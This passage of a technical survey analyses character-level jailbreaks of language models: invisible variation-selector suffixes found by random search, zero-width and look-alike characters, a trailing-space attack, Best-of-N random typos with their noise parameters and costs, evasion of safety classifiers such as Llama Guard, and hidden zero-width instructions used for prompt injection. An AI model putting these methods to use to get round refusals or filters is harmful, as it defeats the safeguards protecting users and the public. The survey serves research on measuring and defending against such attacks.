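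Byte-pair encoding merges only frequent pairs, so the bytes of a rare character usually stay separate. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits U+E0121 into four tokens, one per byte, with the IDs 175, 254, 226 and 94. These IDs differ from the byte values because the tokenizer numbers bytes in its own order. Llama 2's tokenizer works with whole characters, but it also splits a rare character into bytes if the character is missing from its vocabulary, a method called byte fallback.

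### Five ways to change text but not its appearance

The table shows five ways to store text that appears on screen as "cat". It uses the toy tokenizer from earlier, with a token added for each possible byte value.

| Kind of character | Stored text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width character | c, zero-width space (U+200B), a, t | c, three byte tokens, at |
| Look-alike letter | c, Cyrillic а (U+0430), t | c, two byte tokens, t |
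| Reordering control | right-to-left override (U+202E), t, a, c | three byte tokens, t, a, c |
| Deleting control | c, a, x, backspace, t | ca, x, backspace, t |
| Variation selector | c, a, t, U+E0121 | cat, four byte tokens |

Real tokenizers have tokens for many common characters, including Cyrillic letters, so they often need fewer pieces than this.

The zero-width space separates "c" from "at", as the non-canonical tokenization [c, at] does, but it also puts three extra tokens between them. This is about as close as typed text can get to a re-splitting attack. The variation selector in the last row leaves the token "cat" intact and adds tokens after it, so a suffix of selectors is more like a GCG suffix than a re-split request.

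A variation selector normally sets which version of the preceding character is displayed, such as a plain or a coloured check mark. Variation selectors have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, and they remain when text is copied and pasted. Unicode has 256 of them, far more than the handful of zero-width characters that most attacks use.

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, a 2025 paper on hidden text markers, displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 with no visible effect, but warned that some of these could show up in other software. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery as text messages and looked the same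 on Android and iOS. Control characters that delete text are harder to deliver, because most programs omit the deleted text when someone copies a passage.

### Bad Characters

Scammers used these tricks before machine-learning researchers studied them. In 2018, a phishing campaign put zero-width characters into malicious links to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes that campaign and tested zero-width characters on commercial text-analysis services. Two months later, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to look-alikes, reordering and deletion. It appeared at a security conference in 2022 and became the usual starting point for later work.

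Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, three of them commercial, on five tasks: translating, detecting toxic text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and classifying emotions. They allowed up to five edits per text and chose them with an evolutionary search that needed only the model's outputs. The search recombined a pool of 32 candidates for up to ten rounds, keeping those that changed the output most.

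With five edits, the attack forced a chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases on the sentence-pair task, 90.2% on names and 79.2% on emotions, depending on the kind of character. In one translation example, the input displayed as "Send money to account 1234" but stored the digits in reverse after a reordering control character, and the French translation gave the account as 4321.

Zero-width characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's toxicity classifier. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these models' tokenizers discarded the characters before they reached the model, or that the training data had included them.

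These experiments don't show whether such characters can overcome a refusal, because none of the models was a chatbot trained to refuse. According to Boucher and colleagues, the models' tokenizers also replaced every character outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so the models couldn't tell those characters apart. A tokenizer with byte tokens keeps them distinct, which gives an attacker many more inputs to try.

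### Searching for an invisible suffix

Gao and colleagues attacked chat models by leaving the harmful request unchanged and appending 800 variation selectors, or 1,200 for Llama 3.1-8B.

The search starts with a random suffix and a set of possible first words for the reply, such as "Sure" or "Here". At each of 10,000 steps, it replaces ten neighbouring selectors with random ones and keeps the change if the chosen first word becomes more probable. Unlike GCG, it needs no gradients, but it needs the probability of the first word, so an attacker would normally run it on a downloaded copy of the model. The attacker can then paste the finished prompt into any text box that preserves the selectors.

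A single search often fails, so Gao and colleagues ran five rounds. When a suffix succeeded on one request, they saved it along with its first word and used the pair as a starting point for the remaining requests. On Vicuna and Mistral, most successes came in the first two rounds. On the two Llama models, more came in the second to fourth, so reusing earlier successes appears to have helped most on the harder targets.

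The table shows success on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Plain request | Random selectors | Selectors found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Random selectors had almost no effect on the Llama models, so most of the attack's strength comes from the search. On Vicuna and Mistral, random selectors added 16 points, which suggests that a long run of unfamiliar tokens can itself weaken refusal in some models.

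Gao and colleagues also reported higher rates than GCG's, which they list as 54% on Llama 2, 98% on Vicuna and 92% on Mistral. They took those figures from earlier papers, so differences in the requests, judges and number of attempts could explain some of the lead. They cite papers in which two other visible attacks, I-GCG and one that combines a written template with random search, reached 100% on Llama 2. They did not run an embedding attack.

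### What the blocks of tokens cost

Most variation selectors become four tokens, and the attacker can't change one of the four without changing the character. (Gao and colleagues list three tokens for Llama 3.1, but their example omits the first byte, so the true number is probably four.)

An attacker who can choose freely among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens has about 10^18 combinations for four positions. One variation selector fills the same four positions and offers at most 256 options. These options are less varied than their number suggests, because 240 of the selectors begin with the same two bytes and have only four possible third bytes. A suffix of selectors can use fewer than 70 of the 32,000 rows in Llama 2's embedding table.

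The length of the suffix makes up for much of this. On Llama 2, 800 selectors take up about 3,200 tokens, compared with 20 in a standard GCG suffix. They allow more than 10^1,900 combinations, while 20 free tokens allow about 10^90. The small alphabet therefore leaves plenty of combinations to search, though we can't tell from these counts how many of them work. A long suffix also gives the search many places to make small improvements.

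The attack requires a very long prompt. A suffix of 3,200 tokens takes up more than three quarters of the 4,096 that Llama 2 can process at once. A longer suffix doesn't always improve the search. In tests of the first 1,000 steps, 800 selectors raised the probability of the chosen word most on three models, while Llama 3.1 benefited from 1,200.

Repeated sampling also helps the attack. Once the search had found a suffix, Gao and colleagues generated several replies with random variation and counted a success if at least one was harmful. The attack usually needed no more than three attempts on Vicuna, up to ten on Llama 2 and Mistral, and more on Llama 3.1. The reported rates therefore apply to an attacker who can generate several replies.

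A reply counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 10, which is a strict threshold. Still, the rates depend on an automated judge, and with only 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points.

Gao and colleagues also tried the method on prompt injection. The user asked for the sentiment of a text, but the text contained a visible instruction to check for spam instead. With 400 selectors, one round and one reply, all four models followed the injected instruction in all 50 cases. This was an easier target than a harmful request, since the search made the word "Spam" more probable and a spam verdict counted as success.

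### Does the suffix distract the model from the request?

Gao and colleagues argue that the invisible suffix draws the model's attention away from the harmful words. Their evidence is a single example, in which they measured how much each input token affected the model's preference for "Sure" over "Sorry" as the first word of its reply.

For the plain request, the phrase naming the harmful act had the most influence and pushed towards refusal. With the suffix, most of the influence came from the invisible characters, and the request's own words had little. Gao and colleagues call this influence attention, but they measured it by comparing the output with and without each token, not by reading the model's attention weights.

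The suffix's large influence is unsurprising, because the search selected it for making words like "Sure" more probable. The weaker influence of the harmful phrase is more interesting and fits the idea of distraction. But one example can't show how common this pattern is, and a random suffix of the same length might produce the same pattern.

They also plotted the embeddings of prompts with and without the suffix, and the two groups separated clearly. Adding thousands of similar tokens to a prompt would probably separate the groups whether or not the attack worked, so the plot is weak evidence of how the attack gets past refusal.

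### Invisible characters inside words

An attacker can also put selectors between the letters of the request, which splits its words as well as adding tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* because they wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots.

They inserted one, two or three random selectors after every character of grade-school maths problems. They also tested character-level splits without selectors, which separates the effect of splitting from the effect of the selectors. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode off.

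| Version of the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 94.1% |
| One token per character, no selectors | 91.4% |
| One selector after each character | 43.4% |
| Two selectors after each character | 4.7% |
| Three selectors after each character | 2.6% |

On this model, splitting the words lowered the score by less than 3 points and adding one selector per character lowered it by another 48, so almost all of the drop came from the extra tokens.

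Results for other models were very different. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one selector per character and was still 70.6% with three. The Llama models could hardly read the text. The variety of selectors also mattered. In one test on Qwen3-30B, repeating the same selector left accuracy at 67.1%, while drawing from all 256 selectors reduced it to 2.2%.

Some of the accuracy loss came from how the model approached the task. With one selector per character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8% when it was shown a worked example of cleaning up the text before answering. When it rewrote a problem, it produced whole words or large pieces of them instead of copying letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the model filters out much of the noise internally before it starts to write.

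These were maths problems, so they don't show whether the noise weakens refusal. But an attacker who fills a request with invisible characters will have the same difficulty, because many models will no longer understand it. A suffix avoids this by leaving the request's own tokens unchanged.

### Chat models without a search

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested simple character changes on five models and compared the results with those for plain requests. The test used 300 harmful requests and one reply to each. A large judge model labelled the replies, with a separate label for misunderstandings so that confused answers were not counted as refusals. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 93 of 100 randomly chosen replies.

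The look-alike version replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones throughout the request. The zero-width version put a block of 12 invisible characters before the request and another after it, inside the frame "How to … with tool?". A third version used visible emoji in a similar frame. The table shows the share of replies that gave harmful help.

| Model | Plain | Look-alikes | Zero-width | Emoji |
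|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | 12.0% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 7.3% | 9.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 58.7% | 82.3% | 98.7% |

Neither look-alike nor zero-width characters significantly increased harmful replies on any model. Averaged over the five models, the rate of harmful replies was 22.9% for plain requests, 16.9% with look-alikes and 17.2% with zero-width characters.

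The added question words are a more likely cause of the fall on the Gemma models than the zero-width characters, because emoji in a similar frame produced almost the same fall. The zero-width blocks were also outside the request and split none of its words, so this is a weak test of unusual tokenization.

The look-alikes did change the tokens inside words. They made Mistral misunderstand 18% of the requests and Llama 3.2 misunderstand 10%. Llama 3.1 wrote some Cyrillic text in 23 of its 300 replies. All five models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have made them worse at reading altered text.

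*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports much higher average success rates over seven models of 54.2% for zero-width characters, 52.8% for reordering controls and 58.7% for look-alikes from other scripts. But the test used only ten base prompts and relied mainly on keyword rules to judge success, with a manual check of unclear cases. The paper also gives no success rate for the unmodified prompts.

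We can't tell from Sarabamoun's figures how much the special characters added, because the study has no baseline for plain requests. Its most vulnerable model was Mistral-7B, with 92% success for look-alikes, and Maddula found that Mistral-7B complied with 91% of plain requests. Gao and colleagues got a much lower 12%, but they used a stricter judge and a prompt that told Mistral to avoid harmful content.

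Invisible characters can also carry a hidden message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid harmless instructions in trivia questions and checked whether GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and three Claude models obeyed them. One encoding wrote each character of the instruction as eight bits, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible characters. A second encoding used Unicode's tag characters, which are invisible copies of the basic keyboard characters.

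Without help, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When they had a tool for running Python code, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained the encoding, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations.

Which encoding worked best depended on the model. With the tool and an explanation, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters and almost none written in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters. The main difficulty was decoding the message, and the instructions contained nothing the models had reason to refuse. These results matter for agents that read untrusted web pages, but they don't measure how much strange tokens weaken safety training.

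### Classifiers

A classifier is in some ways an easier target than a chat model, because the attacker only needs it to output a wrong label. The text must still make sense to its intended target, which is a person in the case of online abuse and a chat model in the case of a jailbreak.

Boucher and colleagues attacked IBM's toxicity classifier with 250 toxic comments. Look-alikes, reordering and deletion reduced its performance by up to 75%. In one example, invisible edits lowered the toxicity rating of an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%. Their search used the classifier's probabilities, which many services hide. On the sentence-pair task, though, it did almost as well with only the final label.

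Classifiers can also fail without a search. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced random letters with look-alikes to fool a detector that had caught every unaltered sample of AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of the samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Further replacements made no difference. The detector looked for AI authorship and was built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, so these rates may not apply to current safety classifiers.

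*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 larger models on moderating offensive Chinese text. It replaced characters with look-alikes or split them into their component parts, and found that moderation got consistently worse across 176,916 paired comparisons. Chinese allows more of these changes than English because many characters are made of parts that are themselves characters.

Emoji placed inside words split tokens in much the same way as invisible characters, although anyone can see them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used them in *SelfGrader* to test filters that check requests before a chat model answers. Llama Guard let through 90.5% of the altered requests, SelfDefend 43.1%, and SelfGrader, their own filter, 2.2%. The paper gives no figure for the same requests without emoji, so it is unknown how many got through because of the emoji.

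Most emoji attacks that got past the filter still didn't get a harmful reply from the chat model. With Llama Guard in front of Llama 3-8B, nine in ten attacks passed the filter, but only 6.7% of all the attacks ended in a harmful reply.

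## How far do visible typos and random character noise get?

Random typos and capitals can get harmful replies from most models if the attacker tries many times, but any one noisy prompt is unlikely to work. In a large test from December 2024, at least one of 10,000 noisy versions worked for 50% to 95% of requests, depending on the model. The attacker only had to send prompts and read the replies, while the search for invisible suffixes also used the model's probabilities. Some of these successes came from the repeated attempts rather than the noise.

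### A small edit and a large jump

In the toy vocabulary, "cat" is one token. No merge applies to the typo "cst", so the tokenizer returns [c, s, t], using the single-byte token for "s". The model then looks up the rows for those three tokens instead of the row for "cat". Capitalizing a letter has the same effect because "A" and "a" are different bytes, so "cAt" becomes [c, A, t].

The embedding table's row for "cat" need not be near the rows for its letters, so an edit that a reader hardly notices can move the input a long way in embedding space. It can also change the number of vectors, which shifts the position of every later token. Prompt Embedding Optimization, an embedding attack that adjusts a prompt's own vectors, left each vector closer to its original row than to any other. A typo can move the input further than that attack did, but the person typing has much less control over the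 direction.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the usual measure of how different two strings are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. For example, "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2 (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*).

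To calculate the distance between strings S and T, a program compares their first characters. If they match, it drops both and continues. If they differ, it uses

d(S, T) = 1 + min( d(S′, T′), d(S′, T), d(S, T′) )

where S′ and T′ are the strings without their first characters. The three terms stand for replacing, deleting and inserting a character. When one string runs out, the remaining distance is the length of the other.

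The tokens can change a lot even when the edit distance is small or zero. Changing "cat" to "cst" is one edit but produces three new tokens. Splitting "cat" as [c, a, t] also produces three new tokens, with an edit distance of zero.

### Searching for the best edit

Researchers first used character edits to fool classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that sorted news articles into four topics. It read text one character at a time, so every character had its own input vector. For a swap from character a to character b at some position, HotFlip estimates the change in the classifier's loss J as

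∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the inputs that mark which character is present. One run of the model and one gradient calculation are enough to rank every possible swap. GCG later used the same kind of estimate to shortlist token swaps. HotFlip also keeps the ten most promising sequences of edits at each step, so that it can find edits that work well together.

When HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when an attack only counted as a success if the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. In one article about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news to science and technology. People still sorted the edited articles by topic with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

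Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how the model represented misspelled words. After they changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest representations included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". So a one-letter change can greatly alter how a model represents a word, even without a tokenizer that splits words into pieces. They chose such examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

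HotFlip's estimate can't be applied directly to a model with a BPE tokenizer. One character edit can replace several tokens and change their number, so the model has no gradient for a single character. Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead tries edits and measures their effect.

For "cat", Charmer starts with seven positions, the three letters and the four gaps before, between and after them. It then works as follows:

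1. Put a space at each position in turn and measure how much this hurts the classifier.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. At those positions, try every character in the alphabet as well as deletion, and keep the most damaging edit.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong label or the edits reach a limit, usually ten.

The damage is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the attack has succeeded if the damage is positive. Charmer shortlists positions to reduce the number of times it has to run the model. The film-review sentences in one test had about 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 26 letters, trying every single-character edit would take nearly 5,800 runs, while Charmer would need about 750.

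Charmer fooled two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 97% to 100% of examples across five classification tasks, using between one and four edits on average. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used the chat version of Llama 2-7B as a classifier and attacked it with a faster version of the search.

| Task for Llama 2-7B | Charmer | Best word-replacing attack | Charmer's average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
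| Is a film review positive? | 95.5% | 85.8% | 2.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 93.5% | 64.0% | 2.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 97.1% | 90.8% | 1.7 |

Two or three well-chosen typos can change how a chat model labels a text, but changing a label is easier than getting past a refusal.

### One space after the prompt

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) discovered by accident that adding one space to the end of the prompt, after the marker that opens the model's turn, could stop some chat models from refusing. They tested 100 AdvBench requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. Labels assigned by hand matched this method's on 74 of 80 replies.

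| Model | No added space | Added space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Larger models weren't reliably safer. With 13 billion parameters, Vicuna went from 1% to 72% and Guanaco from 12% to 93%, while Llama 2 stayed at 0%.

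Lin and colleagues trace the effect to tokenization. A tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it, so a token that contains only a space is rare in training text. When they tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, numbers were the most common type of token after a lone space. With the space added, many of the models began their replies with a number, which none did without it. A number often starts a numbered list, and a model that begins with a list of steps has skipped the usual opening of a refusal.

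The space at the end of the prompt may also make a refusal harder to start. A reply beginning with "I" would often use a token that includes the space before it. With the space already in the prompt, the model has to use "I" without one, and the tokenizer would rarely split the text that way.

Llama 2 already begins every reply with a space, which probably explains why adding another made no difference. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B, one on 1,000 examples and the other on the same examples with a space in front of each. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the first copy and 23% of the time on the second. Other punctuation marks still worked on the second copy.

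They also used GCG to search for a better single token on Vicuna-7B, after modifying it to allow a space. The best of the five tokens it returned most often was "e", with 81% success. Gradient search can evidently miss a very simple attack.

An attacker needs control of the chat template to make this edit, because the space must come after the marker that opens the model's turn, and a space at the end of the message comes before it. Lin and colleagues present the edit as a way to probe models, not as a practical attack, though they point out that an engineer could easily add a stray space by mistake.

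### Thousands of random typos

Best-of-N jailbreaking does without a search and simply tries a large number of random edits. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, combine three kinds of noise:

- **Scrambled letters.** In words longer than three characters, they shuffle the middle letters with a probability of 0.6 and leave the first and last in place.
- **Random capitals.** They randomly capitalize characters, also with a probability of 0.6.
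- **Character noise.** With a probability of 0.06, they replace a character with its neighbour in the ASCII table, so that "b" becomes "a" or "c".

For example, "describe a sleeping cat" could become "DcSReiBE a SLpeEInG cAU". A person can still read most of it, but almost every word consists of unusual tokens.

The attack sends the noisy request, collects one reply and has GPT-4o judge whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the attack generates new noise and tries again. Hughes and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests and allowed up to 10,000 tries for each. They checked every apparent success by hand, but counted replies that gave only part of the harmful information as successes.

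| Model | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also worked on some models hardened against jailbreaks.

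An attacker satisfied with partial success could spend little. Running 100 samples of each of the 159 requests on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the judge. Running 10,000 samples of each cost about $870 on GPT-4o and $3,400 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These closed models all date from 2024, as do the open-weight models in the two 2026 studies of character noise discussed below, so the rates may not apply to current models.

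### How much does the noise add?

To separate the effect of the noise from that of repeated sampling, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without any changes.

| Model | Plain request, 500 samples | Noisy request, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 23% |

The rates for plain requests are estimates calculated from the improvement factors that Hughes and colleagues report. Their text appears to swap GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the table corrects for this. On all three models, the noise clearly added more than repetition did.

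The noise also worked at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from replies by making the model always pick its most probable next token. Repeating plain requests at this setting gained almost nothing. With noise, the success rate after 10,000 samples was only 0.7% lower than at the normal temperature for Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7% lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that repetition mattered more on Llama 3.1-8B. They sent 100 prompts for each of 100 HarmBench requests.

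| Prompts sent to Llama 3.1-8B | Requests that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|
| The same plain request | 52 |
| Different paraphrases | 69 |
| Different character noise | 89 |

More than half of the successes with noise could therefore have come from repetition alone. Character noise also succeeded on 92 requests with Qwen2.5-7B and 62 with Gemma 2-9B. Without results for repeated plain requests for these two models, it is unclear how much the noise contributed. The judge accepted some replies that did little more than restate the task, so all of these counts may be too high.

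Hughes and colleagues attribute the success of noise to the variety it adds to the input, rather than to any special property of the edits. But variety in wording alone doesn't seem to explain Zhang and colleagues' result. They used about as many distinct paraphrases as noisy prompts, and the noisy prompts succeeded on 20 more requests.

Unusual tokens could plausibly explain the difference, since scrambling and capitals break words into unfamiliar pieces. But the noise also makes the text look misspelled, and a model might react to that instead. Splitting the correctly spelled request into equally small tokens and sampling it just as often could help tell these explanations apart.

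A noisy prompt that has worked once often fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts to the same model another 100 times each. On average, the prompts produced a harmful reply 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found no clear link between the kind of noise that succeeded and the content of the request. Models given lists of successful and failed prompts also failed to identify what distinguished the two groups.

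### How success grows with more samples

Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) after N samples with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly the attack improves. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) was 0.89 after 100 samples, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in samples nearly halved it. If that continued, the attack would succeed on about 88% of requests with 100,000 samples.

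Curves fitted to the first 1,000 samples predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They tended to underestimate success on the models that were easiest to attack, partly because the calculation treated any request that had not yet been broken as impossible to break.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the attack doesn't follow a fixed power law. If each try at a request has an independent chance p of success, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np) when p is small. This probability falls very quickly once N is larger than 1/p. Averaged over a set of requests, it falls more slowly because some requests are far harder than others.

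Suppose each try has a 10% chance of succeeding on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 100 tries per request, the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the easy requests but few of the hard ones, or 55% of all requests. Reaching 82% takes 1,000 tries per request. Hughes and colleagues found that some real requests needed thousands of times as many samples as others. Requests that were hard on one model also tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

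Biroli assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. If so, the share of requests that survive falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, rather than in a straight line as under a power law. To test this, Biroli added random noise to the embeddings of 400 AdvBench requests, up to 10,000 times each, on two Qwen2.5 models. In one case, the exponent of the supposed power law rose from 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after several hundred.

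When fitted to the first 100 tries, Biroli's formula predicted the surviving share after more tries to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. A power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured were below 95%, and a power law fits fairly well over that range. They also found that attack success on GPT-4o rose slightly faster than the law predicted, as Biroli's account would suggest. Biroli's test added noise to the vectors instead of the text, and it extended to cases where the attack had failed on very few requests. The power law is a reasonable summary of the published results for typos but a poor basis for predicting what millions of tries would achieve.

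### Typed noise and noise in the vectors

Biroli also compared character noise with random embedding noise on Qwen2.5-3B, using the same 100 requests. The character noise was a milder variant of the noise Hughes and colleagues used. The table shows the success rate per try for the median request.

| Kind of noise | Success per try |
|---|---|
| Weak embedding noise | 0.5% |
| Character noise | 1.2% |
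| Stronger embedding noise | 4.4% |

Both attacks are random, so a better search doesn't explain the difference between them. In that respect, the comparison is cleaner than one between GCG and an optimized embedding attack.

The absolute rates are unreliable, however. When people checked a sample of this model's replies, they agreed with the automated judge on only 14% of the replies it had flagged as harmful. The judge's errors may not affect both kinds of noise equally, so the ratio between their rates is also uncertain.

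Increasing the embedding noise further didn't raise the success rate, so 4.4% is probably close to the highest rate this kind of noise can reach on the model. Biroli tested only one level of character noise, and a stronger one might narrow the difference or make the requests unreadable.

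## How much of the embedding gap do these inputs recover?

No published study appears to test an embedding attack, a token-substitution attack and an unusual tokenization or character edit under the same conditions, so existing results allow only bounds and rough estimates. With GCG as the baseline, searching for an unusual tokenization of the request recovers at least 18% to 30% of the embedding gap on two small models, and nothing on a third. These figures depend heavily on the baseline. On one hardened model, the estimated share of the gap that random typos recover ranges from 4% to several hundred percent, depending on which published results are used.

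### What the recovered share requires

Let m, t and e be the success rates of the intermediate, token-substitution and embedding attacks. The recovered share is

R = (m − t) / (e − t)

R is 0 if the intermediate attack matches the token attack and 1 if it matches the embedding attack. It is negative if the intermediate attack does worse than the token attack, and above 1 if it beats the embedding attack. If the embedding attack doesn't beat the token attack, there is no gap to recover, so R is meaningless. This happened with appended vectors on Llama 3.2 in tests by Li and colleagues.

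The choice of embedding attack can change R a great deal. On Llama 2 with AdvBench requests, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 37.5% for nanoGCG, 49.2% for appended vectors and 71.7% for PEO, which adjusts the prompt's own vectors. A typed attack that reached 50% in the same test would recover 107% of the gap measured with appended vectors but 37% of the gap measured with PEO.

The three attacks should also be compared using the same model, requests, judge, number of replies and amount of computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the number of replies matters. After 250 steps of GCG, one reply per request gave a success rate of 37% on Llama 3.1-8B and 20% on Gemma 3 1B. With 50 replies, the rates were 79% and 87%, so Gemma's rate rose above Llama's. Sampling 50 replies to the plain request,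 with no attack, succeeded 46% of the time on Llama 3.1. An intermediate attack that had no effect could therefore seem to beat GCG by 9 points if it had 50 replies and GCG had one.

Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, so 250 steps take about as much as 23,000 replies. At that rate, 10,000 tries of Best-of-N jailbreaking, the random-typo attack, take about as much computation as 109 GCG steps. The true figure is somewhat higher because the model has to read a new prompt on every try.

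Ignoring these conditions can produce absurd results. On Llama 3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues reached 80% with invisible suffixes, while Dubey and colleagues measured 44% for I-GCG, 58% for appended vectors and 100% for random embedding noise. Combining these numbers gives a recovered share of 257% if appended vectors are the embedding attack used for comparison, and 64% if noise is. Neither figure is meaningful, because the two studies used the same model but different requests, judges and sampling.

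The studies that come closest each lack at least one of the three attacks:

| Study | Intermediate attack | Token-substitution attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dubey and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Geh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Only figures from other papers | No |
| Hughes and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

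Biroli compared typed noise with embedding noise on the same model and requests. The comparison did not include a token-substitution attack, and people rarely agreed with the judge it used.

### A lower bound when the embedding attack is missing

A success rate can't exceed 1, so e − t is at most 1 − t. If the intermediate attack beats the token attack, replacing e with 1 makes the denominator larger and the share smaller. This gives a lower bound:

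R ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t)

The bound assumes that an embedding attack would beat the token attack. The bound also works for average StrongREJECT scores, which have the same maximum of 1.

Geh and colleagues report m and t. On Llama 3 with AdvBench requests, their search for an unusual tokenization scored 0.275 and GCG scored 0.073. The share is therefore at least 0.202 / 0.927, or 22%. The table gives the same calculation for all their models and requests.

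| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | at least 22% | at least 30% | at least 26% |
| OLMo 2 | at least 18% | at least 18% | at least 20% |
| Gemma 2 | none | none | none |

"None" means the search scored below GCG. Its score was slightly lower on Masterkey (0.290 versus 0.291) and much lower on Malicious (0.104 versus 0.385). When m is below t, the same expression gives an upper limit on R, which is −46% for Malicious.

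The true shares on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are probably higher than the bounds. An embedding attack would average 1 only if it drew a fully specific and convincing answer to every request, and the Llama 3 model in this test has only a billion parameters. If an embedding attack averaged 0.7 on AdvBench, the share for Llama 3 would be 32%, and at an average of 0.5 it would be 47%.

The AdvBench bound falls from 22% to 18% on Llama 3 and from 18% to 10% on OLMo 2 when calculated with the success rates from Geh and colleagues' second, stricter judge.

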